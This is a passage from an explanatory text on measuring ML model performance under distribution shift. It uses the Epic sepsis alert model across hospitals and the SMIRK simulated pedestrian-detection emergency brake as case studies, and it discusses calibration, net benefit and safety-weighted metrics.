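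The number of shifts matters too, and it is often much smaller than the number of cases. The WILDS tissue dataset has 455,954 images, but they come from only five hospitals. Suppose that a developer tests a system at n sites, chosen at random from all the sites where it will run, and that it meets its limit at every one. With 95% confidence, the share of sites where it would fail is then at most

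1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails at none of five sites, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of sites where it would fail is 45%. To lower that bound to 5%, the developer needs 59 sites with no failures. More images from the same five hospitals would make the estimate for each hospital more precise but would hardly reduce the uncertainty about a sixth.

This calculation also assumes that new sites resemble a random draw from the same population. That assumption fails for later dates, because next year's malware is not a random sample of past malware. In the four-year test by Kan and colleagues, Drebin's F1 rose over three consecutive quarters, from 0.40 to 0.43 to 0.55, then fell to 0.14 in the final quarter.

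## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and it is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which alerts begin. Because hundreds of hospitals use the same model, researchers have been able to measure how its precision and recall vary between groups of patients.

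### Version 1 outside the developer's hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which estimates risk by adding up weighted items from a patient's record. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three later studies by outside researchers, covering 922,754 admissions at 11 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65, and no site exceeded 0.72.

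*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of those 843 cases involved a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, which limits how much the alerts could have added to ordinary care.

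Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the labels, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by predicting what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores made after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of onset. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

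The model's performance also varied with the patients each hospital treated. In Patel and colleagues' results for nine hospitals in one network, the model had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at each of the two where fewer than 5% did. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so the likelier explanation is that hospitals with more sepsis also have more patients who are very ill for other reasons and whom the model has trouble distinguishing from sepsis patients.

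A hospital's patients can also change. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts rose sharply at 24 US hospitals even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The number of alerts alone could not show whether sepsis or false alarms had increased.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which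 had fine-tuned it first. It defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. For each site, the researchers found the score threshold that gave 60% recall, then measured the model's performance at that threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gave 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
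| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. At the same recall, version 1 had a precision of only 7% to 14%. But no single threshold would suit all four sites. Alerting at a score of 30 would give a recall below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at Emory. This difference remained even though every site had fine-tuned the model. The results cannot show how the model would perform without fine-tuning.

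MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest precision. In the odds form of the precision formula, the ratio of recall to false positive rate is multiplied by the odds that a patient has sepsis. That ratio was 15 at MetroHealth and only 5 in Oregon, but the odds of sepsis were almost four times as high in Oregon, so Oregon's precision was higher. With Oregon's prevalence and the same error rates, MetroHealth would have had a precision of about 51%. Michigan and Emory had similar prevalences, so their precision differed mostly because Michigan's false positive rate was almost three times as high.

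Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in error rates. The model seems better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon data also came only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and stay longer.

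The 60% recall figure also leaves out some patients. In the first hour of care, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they counted as misses, recall would be about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital that adopts a recall requirement has to decide whether the requirement covers patients whom the model cannot score in time.

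### Counting patients or counting predictions

A typical encounter at Michigan produced 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. One high score flags the whole encounter, so longer stays give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. When Wong, Currey and colleagues instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the false positive rate was 4% at both sites. Precision was 2% to 4% per score, compared with 13% to 26% per encounter.

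Measured recall and precision also depend on the time allowed between alert and sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments, where it raised alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, recall was 14.7% and precision 7.6%. When sepsis at any point in the encounter counted, recall was 41.5% and precision 31.4%. The second method counts even late alerts as correct, and in half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the onset.

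*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods of counting to the same patients. The study covered 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The hospitals ran version 2 without fine-tuning it or showing its scores to staff. The alert threshold was 25.

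To count by patient, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. To count by prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. They then averaged the results over those hours.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
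|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| By prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is biased in the model's favour. It chooses which scores to evaluate based on the outcome, which nobody knows when an alert appears. If a patient has a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method discards Monday's alarm. It also measures recall over eight hours but the false positive rate over a whole stay, so the AUROC that combines them does not correspond to any decision a clinician faces. Finally, patients without sepsis had little time to trigger false alarms, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

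The last of these effects could reverse at a different hospital. If patients without sepsis usually stay for a week, they have a week to trigger a false alarm, while each patient with sepsis still has only eight hours to trigger a correct one. Counting by patient would then make the model look worse.

Counting by prediction has problems too, as Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge. The results depend on the length of the window and the time horizon, and are harder to interpret clinically. They also vary widely between studies. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour horizon, well above 0.62. Part of this difference may come from fine-tuning, and part from the averaging by hour, which compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the early onset of most sepsis doesn't raise the model's AUROC.

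A nurse who receives alerts throughout a shift needs the precision per prediction, which is the chance that the latest alert is correct. Precision per patient is more useful for a decision made once in a stay, such as whether to put someone on a watch list.

### A change in the definition of sepsis

Precision and recall depend on which definition of sepsis researchers use, even when the patients and scores are the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three definitions on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, which had trained version 2 on their own data. In the results below, AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

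| Definition | Main use | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

AUROC was highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, while AUPRC was highest under Sepsis-3, which had the highest prevalence. A degradation limit for sepsis alerts therefore has to include the definition it uses.

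The choice of patients also affects AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the overall score reflects the easier task of telling very ill people from those well enough to go home. The same effect may help explain MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92, since half its encounters lasted about five hours or less.

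### Net benefit

A hospital can't tell from these figures alone whether the alerts do more good than harm. It also has to decide how many unnecessary responses it would accept to help one patient with sepsis.

Suppose responding to an alert brings a benefit B if the patient has sepsis and a harm H if not. Responding becomes worthwhile at the risk of sepsis t where the expected benefit, tB, equals the expected harm, (1 − t)H, so H/B = t/(1 − t). A hospital that sets t at 5% is willing to accept 19 unnecessary responses for each useful one. The right threshold depends on the response. Taking another look at the patient does little harm and justifies a low t, while giving strong antibiotics calls for a higher one.

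Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract false positives from true positives:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero, and the highest possible net benefit is the prevalence. A useful model has to have a higher net benefit than both alerting for nobody and alerting for everyone.

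At Michigan, prevalence was 4.1%, recall 0.60 and the false positive rate 0.17. Per patient, this gives 0.041 × 0.60 = 0.0246 true positives and 0.959 × 0.17 = 0.163 false positives. At t = 5%, the net benefit is 0.0246 − 0.163/19, or about +0.016, which is equivalent to finding 16 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Alerting for every patient would give −0.009. At t = 15%, each false positive counts more than three times as much, and the net benefit falls to −0.004, so the hospital would do better with no alerts than with this alert threshold.

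| Site | Net benefit at t = 5% | Net benefit at t = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Oregon | +0.032 | +0.019 |
| Emory | +0.018 | +0.011 |
| MetroHealth | +0.009 | +0.004 |

MetroHealth has the lowest net benefit at 5% despite its high AUROC, because so few of its patients had sepsis. Michigan is the only site where net benefit changes sign, because its precision is 13%. Net benefit is positive exactly when TP/FP is greater than t/(1 − t), or equivalently when precision is greater than t. An alert is therefore better than none only when t is below the alert's precision. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses precision and calibration to explain the same comparison.

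A negative result at one threshold does not mean Michigan should switch the model off. The threshold of 14 came from the 60% recall target, not from t. If staff should act only at a risk of 15% or more, the hospital could raise the threshold, which would lower recall but probably remove many false alarms. Dutta and colleagues also found a net benefit only at low values of t, where false positives matter least.

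People can reasonably disagree about t. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging over the plausible range, such as 5% to 20%, rather than relying on one value. This avoids treating t as if it were known exactly, but an average could hide a change in the sign of net benefit, like Michigan's. A decision curve, which plots net benefit against t, shows where the sign changes.

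### How a shift affects calibration

A hospital can apply a threshold of t directly only if the scores match real risks. Singh described version 1's score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, so an alert threshold of 6 should have meant a 6% risk. But Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the score was poorly calibrated. Version 2's score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and that precision never exceeded 50% even at the highest thresholds. Each hospital therefore has to work out from its own patients what risk a given score represents, and do so again when its patients change.

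Poor calibration can make a useful model harmful without changing its AUROC. Suppose a hospital acts at a predicted risk of 5%, and after a shift the model overstates risk threefold. Patients with a predicted risk of 6% now have a real risk of 2%. Among 1,000 of them, staff would respond usefully to 20 and unnecessarily to 980. The 5% threshold implies that each unnecessary response counts as 1/19 of a true positive, so the net loss is equal to about 32 true positives.

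A study of ovarian tumours shows how much calibration can change on later patients. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model developed on data from 1999 to 2012 that estimates the chance that a tumour is malignant. Among 894 women from 2015 to 2019, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the predictions by fitting a second regression from the predicted risks to the actual outcomes, which left the AUROC unchanged.

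Accuracy and F1 fell after this correction. Doctors often use ADNEX with a 10% threshold, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as unnecessary major surgery. The corrected risks were higher, so more women were above the threshold, which raised recall but lowered specificity and precision. This could be a good trade under the nine-to-one weighting, but accuracy and F1 do not use that weighting. A team that monitored F1 would have mistaken the improved calibration for degradation.

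Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can stay well calibrated after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling predictions. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients may do badly because they were not treated, and the predictions will look accurate.

### Which metrics to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. The first was whether a measure is "proper", meaning that incorrect probabilities can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. The second was whether it either measures purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. Every measure based on classification at a threshold, including precision and recall, failed the first at most medically relevant thresholds.

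*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. An earlier version of the paper makes the same recommendations.

Van Calster and colleagues also object to minimum recall requirements, such as a rule that a test must find at least 90% of cancers. Depending on specificity and prevalence, the same minimum can require very different risk thresholds, which imply very different views of how bad a false alarm is. The sepsis results support this, since a recall of 60% meant flagging 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth.

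Net benefit lets avoided false alarms offset missed cases. At t = 15%, stopping all alerts at Michigan would raise net benefit from −0.004 to zero, but recall would also fall to zero. That is acceptable if t reflects all the harms and staff have other ways of finding sepsis. If the alert is the main protection against a missed case, a separate limit on misses is easier to defend, provided that the hospital also measures how many false alarms the limit causes.

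### When false alerts become a safety problem

With version 2, staff at the four health systems would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. An interviewee told MedCity News (2021) that repeated warnings from version 1 distressed nurses by making them wonder whether they were failing the patient. Alerts about patients whom doctors are already treating increase the staff's workload and provide no new information.

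False alerts can reduce the number of patients who get help. Suppose a model finds 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 90% of its alerts, so 54% of cases get a response. The hospital then lowers the alert threshold, which raises recall to 75% but adds so many false alerts that staff act on only 65% of alerts. The share of cases that get a response falls to 49%. A recall requirement for a system that relies on people therefore also needs a limit on alerts, preferably one based on how staff respond in practice.

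Many hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced alerts, although precision stayed low. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with the same eight-hour rule, AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute the drop to early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, which mute later alerts that would have been correct. A muted alert does less harm if the first one led a nurse to watch the patient closely than if the nurse dismissed it.

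There is little direct evidence that the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study, by Cull and others, in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts began. The study compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced, and identified sepsis from billing codes. If greater awareness led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis would have fallen even if the alerts saved no lives.

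## Pedestrian detection for emergency braking

Unlike a sepsis alert, which leaves the decision to a nurse or doctor, an automatic emergency brake acts by itself within seconds. It can injure people by failing to brake for a pedestrian or by braking hard for no reason. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built one, called SMIRK, and published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because SMIRK's safety case is public, outsiders can check whether its numbers support its requirements. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

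### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK's radar tracks objects in front of the car. If the car would hit one in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. The network draws a box around anything it scores above a confidence threshold. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector then rejects the object if it looks too different from the training images. If the object passes both this check and a check against simple physical rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground, the car brakes with full force.

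The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects objects with a large reconstruction error.

SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and braking for no reason, which they call ghost braking. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake in time, but a collision is likely to kill the pedestrian. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. SMIRK therefore has limits on both kinds of error.

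| Quantity | Limit | Distance to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | At least 93% | Within 80 m |
| Miss rate | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Runs of five images with no more than one miss | At least 99% | Within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |

SMIRK also has to process at least ten images per second. The 80 m distance fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h travels 78 m in that time.

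### Counting errors in video

A false positive rate is normally the share of negatives that are wrongly flagged, but an object detector's true negatives cannot be counted. As Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) note in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, an image contains infinitely many places where the detector could have drawn a box and correctly did not. SMIRK's requirement instead limits false positives per image to 0.1%, or one in every 1,000 images. At ten images per second, that allows one false positive for every 100 seconds in which the radar reports an object on a collision course.

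A detection can count as a false positive even when braking would be right, so not every false positive in this count means ghost braking. A box is correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a box around only part of a pedestrian can count as a false positive. On one of SMIRK's test sets, all 13 false positives that remained within 80 m after OOD detection were poorly fitting boxes around real pedestrians.

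The miss rate per image can also be misleading. Suppose two systems each miss the pedestrian in 7% of images. The first misses images at random, so it will almost certainly detect the pedestrian within the first few of the 40 images it receives over four seconds. The second misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image and always detects the rest, so it never brakes for about one pedestrian in fourteen.

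This is why SMIRK also has a limit on misses over runs of five images. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) likewise says that a safety requirement may limit the number of successive errors as well as the average failure rate. The five-image rule is stricter than the 7% limit. If misses were random and occurred at a rate of 7%, about 4.2% of runs would contain two or more, while the rule allows 1%. A system with random misses would need a miss rate of about 3.3% or lower to meet the rule.

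The rule still doesn't fully separate the two systems. The second is far more dangerous, but it would fail 7% of runs, not much more than the first. The share of encounters in which the system detects the pedestrian too late to stop would separate them better.

### Where the 93% came from

Borg and colleagues adapted most of their requirements from an earlier system for detecting pedestrians at crossings. The 93% target comes from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method for building safety cases for machine learning components. The example requires a component to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues use it to illustrate a performance requirement and do not derive the number from an accident rate. They state that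 examples in the guidance serve only as clarification.

Borg and colleagues checked the target in a feasibility analysis and again in system tests. These checks can show that SMIRK can meet the target, but not that a system meeting it is safe enough, since a target of 90% could have passed the same checks.

The AMLAS guidance calls for a stronger basis than this. Under it, engineers have to establish the acceptable risk before they write requirements for the machine learning component. They can draw on sources such as the performance of an existing system, established safety standards, and the views of experts who understand the physics or the law involved. SMIRK's four-second rule has some basis of this kind because Borg and colleagues, who also took their rule from an earlier design, checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

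Justifying 93% in a similar way would require working back from a tolerable injury rate, using the formula for harm per hour. The share of misses that end in harm would depend on how often the driver brakes when the system does not. The hazard analysis rates the driver's ability to intervene as high, but the 93% does not depend on that rating. If drivers rely on the system and pay less attention, the same miss rate will lead to more injuries.

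### What the reported rates measure

Borg and colleagues divided the simulator's eight human figures between three datasets. They trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a businessman. Developers tested it on two other figures (the internal test data), and a separate team then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker (the verification data). Each dataset also included simple shapes, such as cones or cubes, to represent objects that should not trigger braking. The roads and weather were the same in all three datasets, so the tests involved only a narrow distribution shift, to new people and objects.

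These are the results on the verification data, with the names that Borg and colleagues use for the rates.

| Rate | Limit in the results table | Detector alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "TP rate" within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| "FN rate" within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

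On the internal test data, Borg and colleagues calculated the "TP rate" by dividing 101,320 true positives by all 105,588 images within 80 m, which gives 96.0%. This differs from recall, the usual meaning of "true positive rate", because 4,095 of those images contained no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore have had a "TP rate" of only 96.1%. Dividing by the 101,493 images that did contain a pedestrian gives a recall of 99.8%.

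Dividing by all images lowers the TP rate, which makes the detector look worse than it is, but it also lowers the miss rate, which makes the detector look better. The effect is small here because about 97% of the test images contain a pedestrian. With the OOD detector, the miss rate within 50 m on the verification data is 3.4% when calculated only over images with a pedestrian, rather than 3.2% over all images. On data from ordinary driving, both formulas would give misleading results. If only 1% of images contained a pedestrian, a perfect detector would have a "TP rate" of 1% and fail the 93% requirement, while a detector that missed every pedestrian would have an "FN rate" of 1% and meet the 7% limit.

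The results table also uses a weaker limit for runs of images than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of runs have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may have two or more, but the table allows 3%. With the OOD detector, 2.3% of runs had two or more misses, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement's. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

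The 2.3% also shows that the misses were clustered. SMIRK's overall miss rate within 80 m was about 2.0%, and if those misses had been random, only about 0.4% of runs would have contained two or more. SMIRK's design can lengthen these clusters, because once the OOD detector rejects an object, SMIRK rejects it in all later images. One mistaken rejection can therefore prevent the car from braking for that pedestrian.

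### Precision when most objects are not pedestrians

The detector alone had a precision of 99.8% on the verification data within 80 m, but very few of those images contained anything it could mistake for a pedestrian. The counts for the subsets of the data imply that only 708 of the 158,066 images showed a cube or pyramid, and that the detector mistook the object for a pedestrian in 306 of them (43%).

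In use, SMIRK's camera network examines an image only when the radar has detected an object on a collision course. The relevant prevalence is therefore the share of those objects that are pedestrians. Nobody has measured this share for SMIRK, but precision depends heavily on it. With a recall of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 43% on other objects, the detector alone would have the following precision.

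| Share of objects that are pedestrians | Precision |
|---|---|
| 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 20% |

The false positive rate of 43% was measured on two simple shapes, so it could be very different for deer, rubbish bins or road signs. The OOD detector rejected all the shapes, and if it did as well on real objects, precision would rise close to 100% at any of these prevalences. But the 708 images came from only a few dozen simulated crossings by the same two shapes, so they provide little evidence about other objects. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator limits the variety of negative examples, since nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it.

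Like precision, the limit on false positives per image depends on the test set's mix of pedestrians and other objects. On the verification data, the limit of 0.1% of images allows 158 false positives, so a detector could mistake 22% of the images of cubes and pyramids for pedestrians and still meet it. Adding more images of pedestrians would make the limit easier to meet. For ghost braking, a limit on the share of non-pedestrian objects that trigger the brake would be more useful, because it would not depend on this mix.

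The confidence threshold also worked less well on new objects. Borg and colleagues set it at 0.448 to give false positives in 0.1% of images in part of the development data, where the only shape was a cylinder. With spheres and cones in the internal test data, the rate rose to 0.42%.

### What the OOD detector cost

Within 50 m on the verification data, the OOD detector reduced false positives from 178 to 21 but increased misses from 165 to 2,927. On the internal test data, it had added only 20 misses, from 173 to 193, so the developers had little reason to expect a problem before the final test.

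The extra misses were concentrated on one of the three figures.

| Figure in the verification data | Misses by detector alone | Misses with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

These counts cover all distances, and most of the misses for the child were at more than 80 m. The group that Borg and colleagues call "males" contains only the construction worker, who accounts for 92% of the misses that the OOD detector added. He may have looked too different from the three figures in the training data. An autoencoder measures only how unfamiliar an object looks, so it can reject an unusual-looking person for the same reason it rejects a cone.

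The average miss rate meets the requirement, but the rate for the construction worker does not. Each pedestrian figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 m should show the construction worker. That would put his miss rate at that distance at about 9%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.8% within 50 m. Burton suggests that a requirement can also call for errors to be distributed equally across classes of input, which would have exposed the problem. The failure matters in practice because construction workers often work on or beside roads.

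The system tests did not reveal it either. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, four of them with the construction worker, and SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in every one. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 25 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away, which left too little room to stop. In one, the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s, and in the other it barely slowed.

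The value of the OOD detector depends on what share of objects on a collision course are pedestrians and how much worse a miss is than a ghost braking. Within 80 m, the detector lowered the false positive rate on shapes from 43% to zero and raised the miss rate by 1.8 percentage points. If half of the objects are pedestrians, it does more good than harm unless a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a ghost braking. If 90% are pedestrians, this threshold falls to about 2.6. This is the same kind of weighting as net benefit for sepsis alerts, and it assumes every miss is equally harmful.

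### Measuring errors by how they change the car's plan

Some misses are more harmful than others, but ordinary recall counts them all the same. Failing to detect a parked car far down the road may make no difference, while missing a car that brakes just ahead could be fatal. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose measuring how much a detector's errors change what the car would do. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), uses a planner, which is a program that predicts where the car will go. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories to predict the car's position over the next four seconds from a map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run the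 planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D(P_t ‖ Q_t), summed over the future time steps t

P_t is the probability distribution of the car's position at time t given the true objects, and Q_t is the distribution given the detected objects. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P × ln(P/Q) over all possible positions. A perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

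Suppose, for simplicity, that the planner can only drive on or stop. Given the true objects, it assigns a 90% chance to driving on and 10% to stopping. If the detector reports a non-existent pedestrian in front of the car, these chances might be reversed. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. A non-existent pedestrian behind the car might change the chances only to 89% and 11%, for a divergence of about 0.0005. Both errors are single false positives, but PKL penalises the first over 3,000 times as much.

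Philion and colleagues tested the PKL metric on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they removed five vehicles at a time from the detections, PKL was worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast. The benchmark's standard score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and similar properties, stayed about the same.

Philion and colleagues also compared PKL with human judgement. They showed online workers pairs of faulty detections for the same scene, chosen because PKL and the standard score disagreed about them, and asked which was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, covering 75 scenes. Because the pairs were limited to disagreements, this does not mean that PKL is right 79% of the time. Philion and colleagues also note that some workers may not have understood the task. The workers judged danger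 from short animations, which is weaker evidence than a link to actual collisions.

PKL measures how much a detector's errors change the car's plan, which may not match the harm they could cause. One leading detector had its best PKL in a scene where it reported several people who did not exist. The car was waiting at a traffic light, so those errors did not affect its plan. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that detecting people on the pavement would matter for a robotaxi, and they recommend PKL as an alternative to metrics that ignore context, not as the only measure. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that researchers compute PKL for each sample and then take the mean and median over the dataset. However, disastrous errors in a few samples would not change the median.

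*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL was somewhat correlated with mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each type of object, but the two metrics responded differently to dense traffic, speed, bends and intersections. The choice of metric therefore matters most when a system's operating conditions include many such situations.

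### Weighting objects by distance and collision course

Ceccarelli and Montecchi avoid the planner and calculate each object's danger directly from its position and velocity. They assume that the car and the object keep their current velocities, and work out three quantities: the distance between them now (d), the closest that they will come to each other (r), and the time until they do (t). Each has a maximum beyond which it no longer matters. The weight for distance is

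κ_d = 1 − (d/D_max)², or zero if d is greater than D_max

The weights κ_r and κ_t have the same form. The object's overall weight combines all three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

For example, with maximums of 50 m, 10 m and 8 seconds, an oncoming car 30 m away that will pass within 2 m in three seconds has a weight of 0.998. A car 40 m away and moving further away gets no weight for r or t, so its weight is 0.36, all from its current distance. If a detector finds only one of the two cars, ordinary recall is 50%. Recall weighted by danger is 73% if it finds the oncoming car and 27% if it finds the other, assuming it estimates their positions and speeds correctly.

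Ceccarelli and Montecchi call this measure safety-weighted recall. They pair it with reliability-weighted precision, which penalises false positives more when they appear close to the car or on a collision course, since those are the ones that make it brake. Their formulas are

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ over objects found / (Σ κ over objects found + Σ κ over objects missed)

reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ over objects found / (Σ κ′ over objects found + Σ κ′ over false positives)

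where κ uses the object's true position and velocity and κ′ uses the detector's estimates. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

Mixing true and estimated weights can hide missed objects. Suppose a detector finds one object with a true weight of 0.5 but estimates its weight as 1, and misses another object with a weight of 0.5. Its safety-weighted recall is 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or 100%, although it missed half of the danger. For a safety requirement, it would be better to use the true weights throughout and limit errors in position and speed separately.

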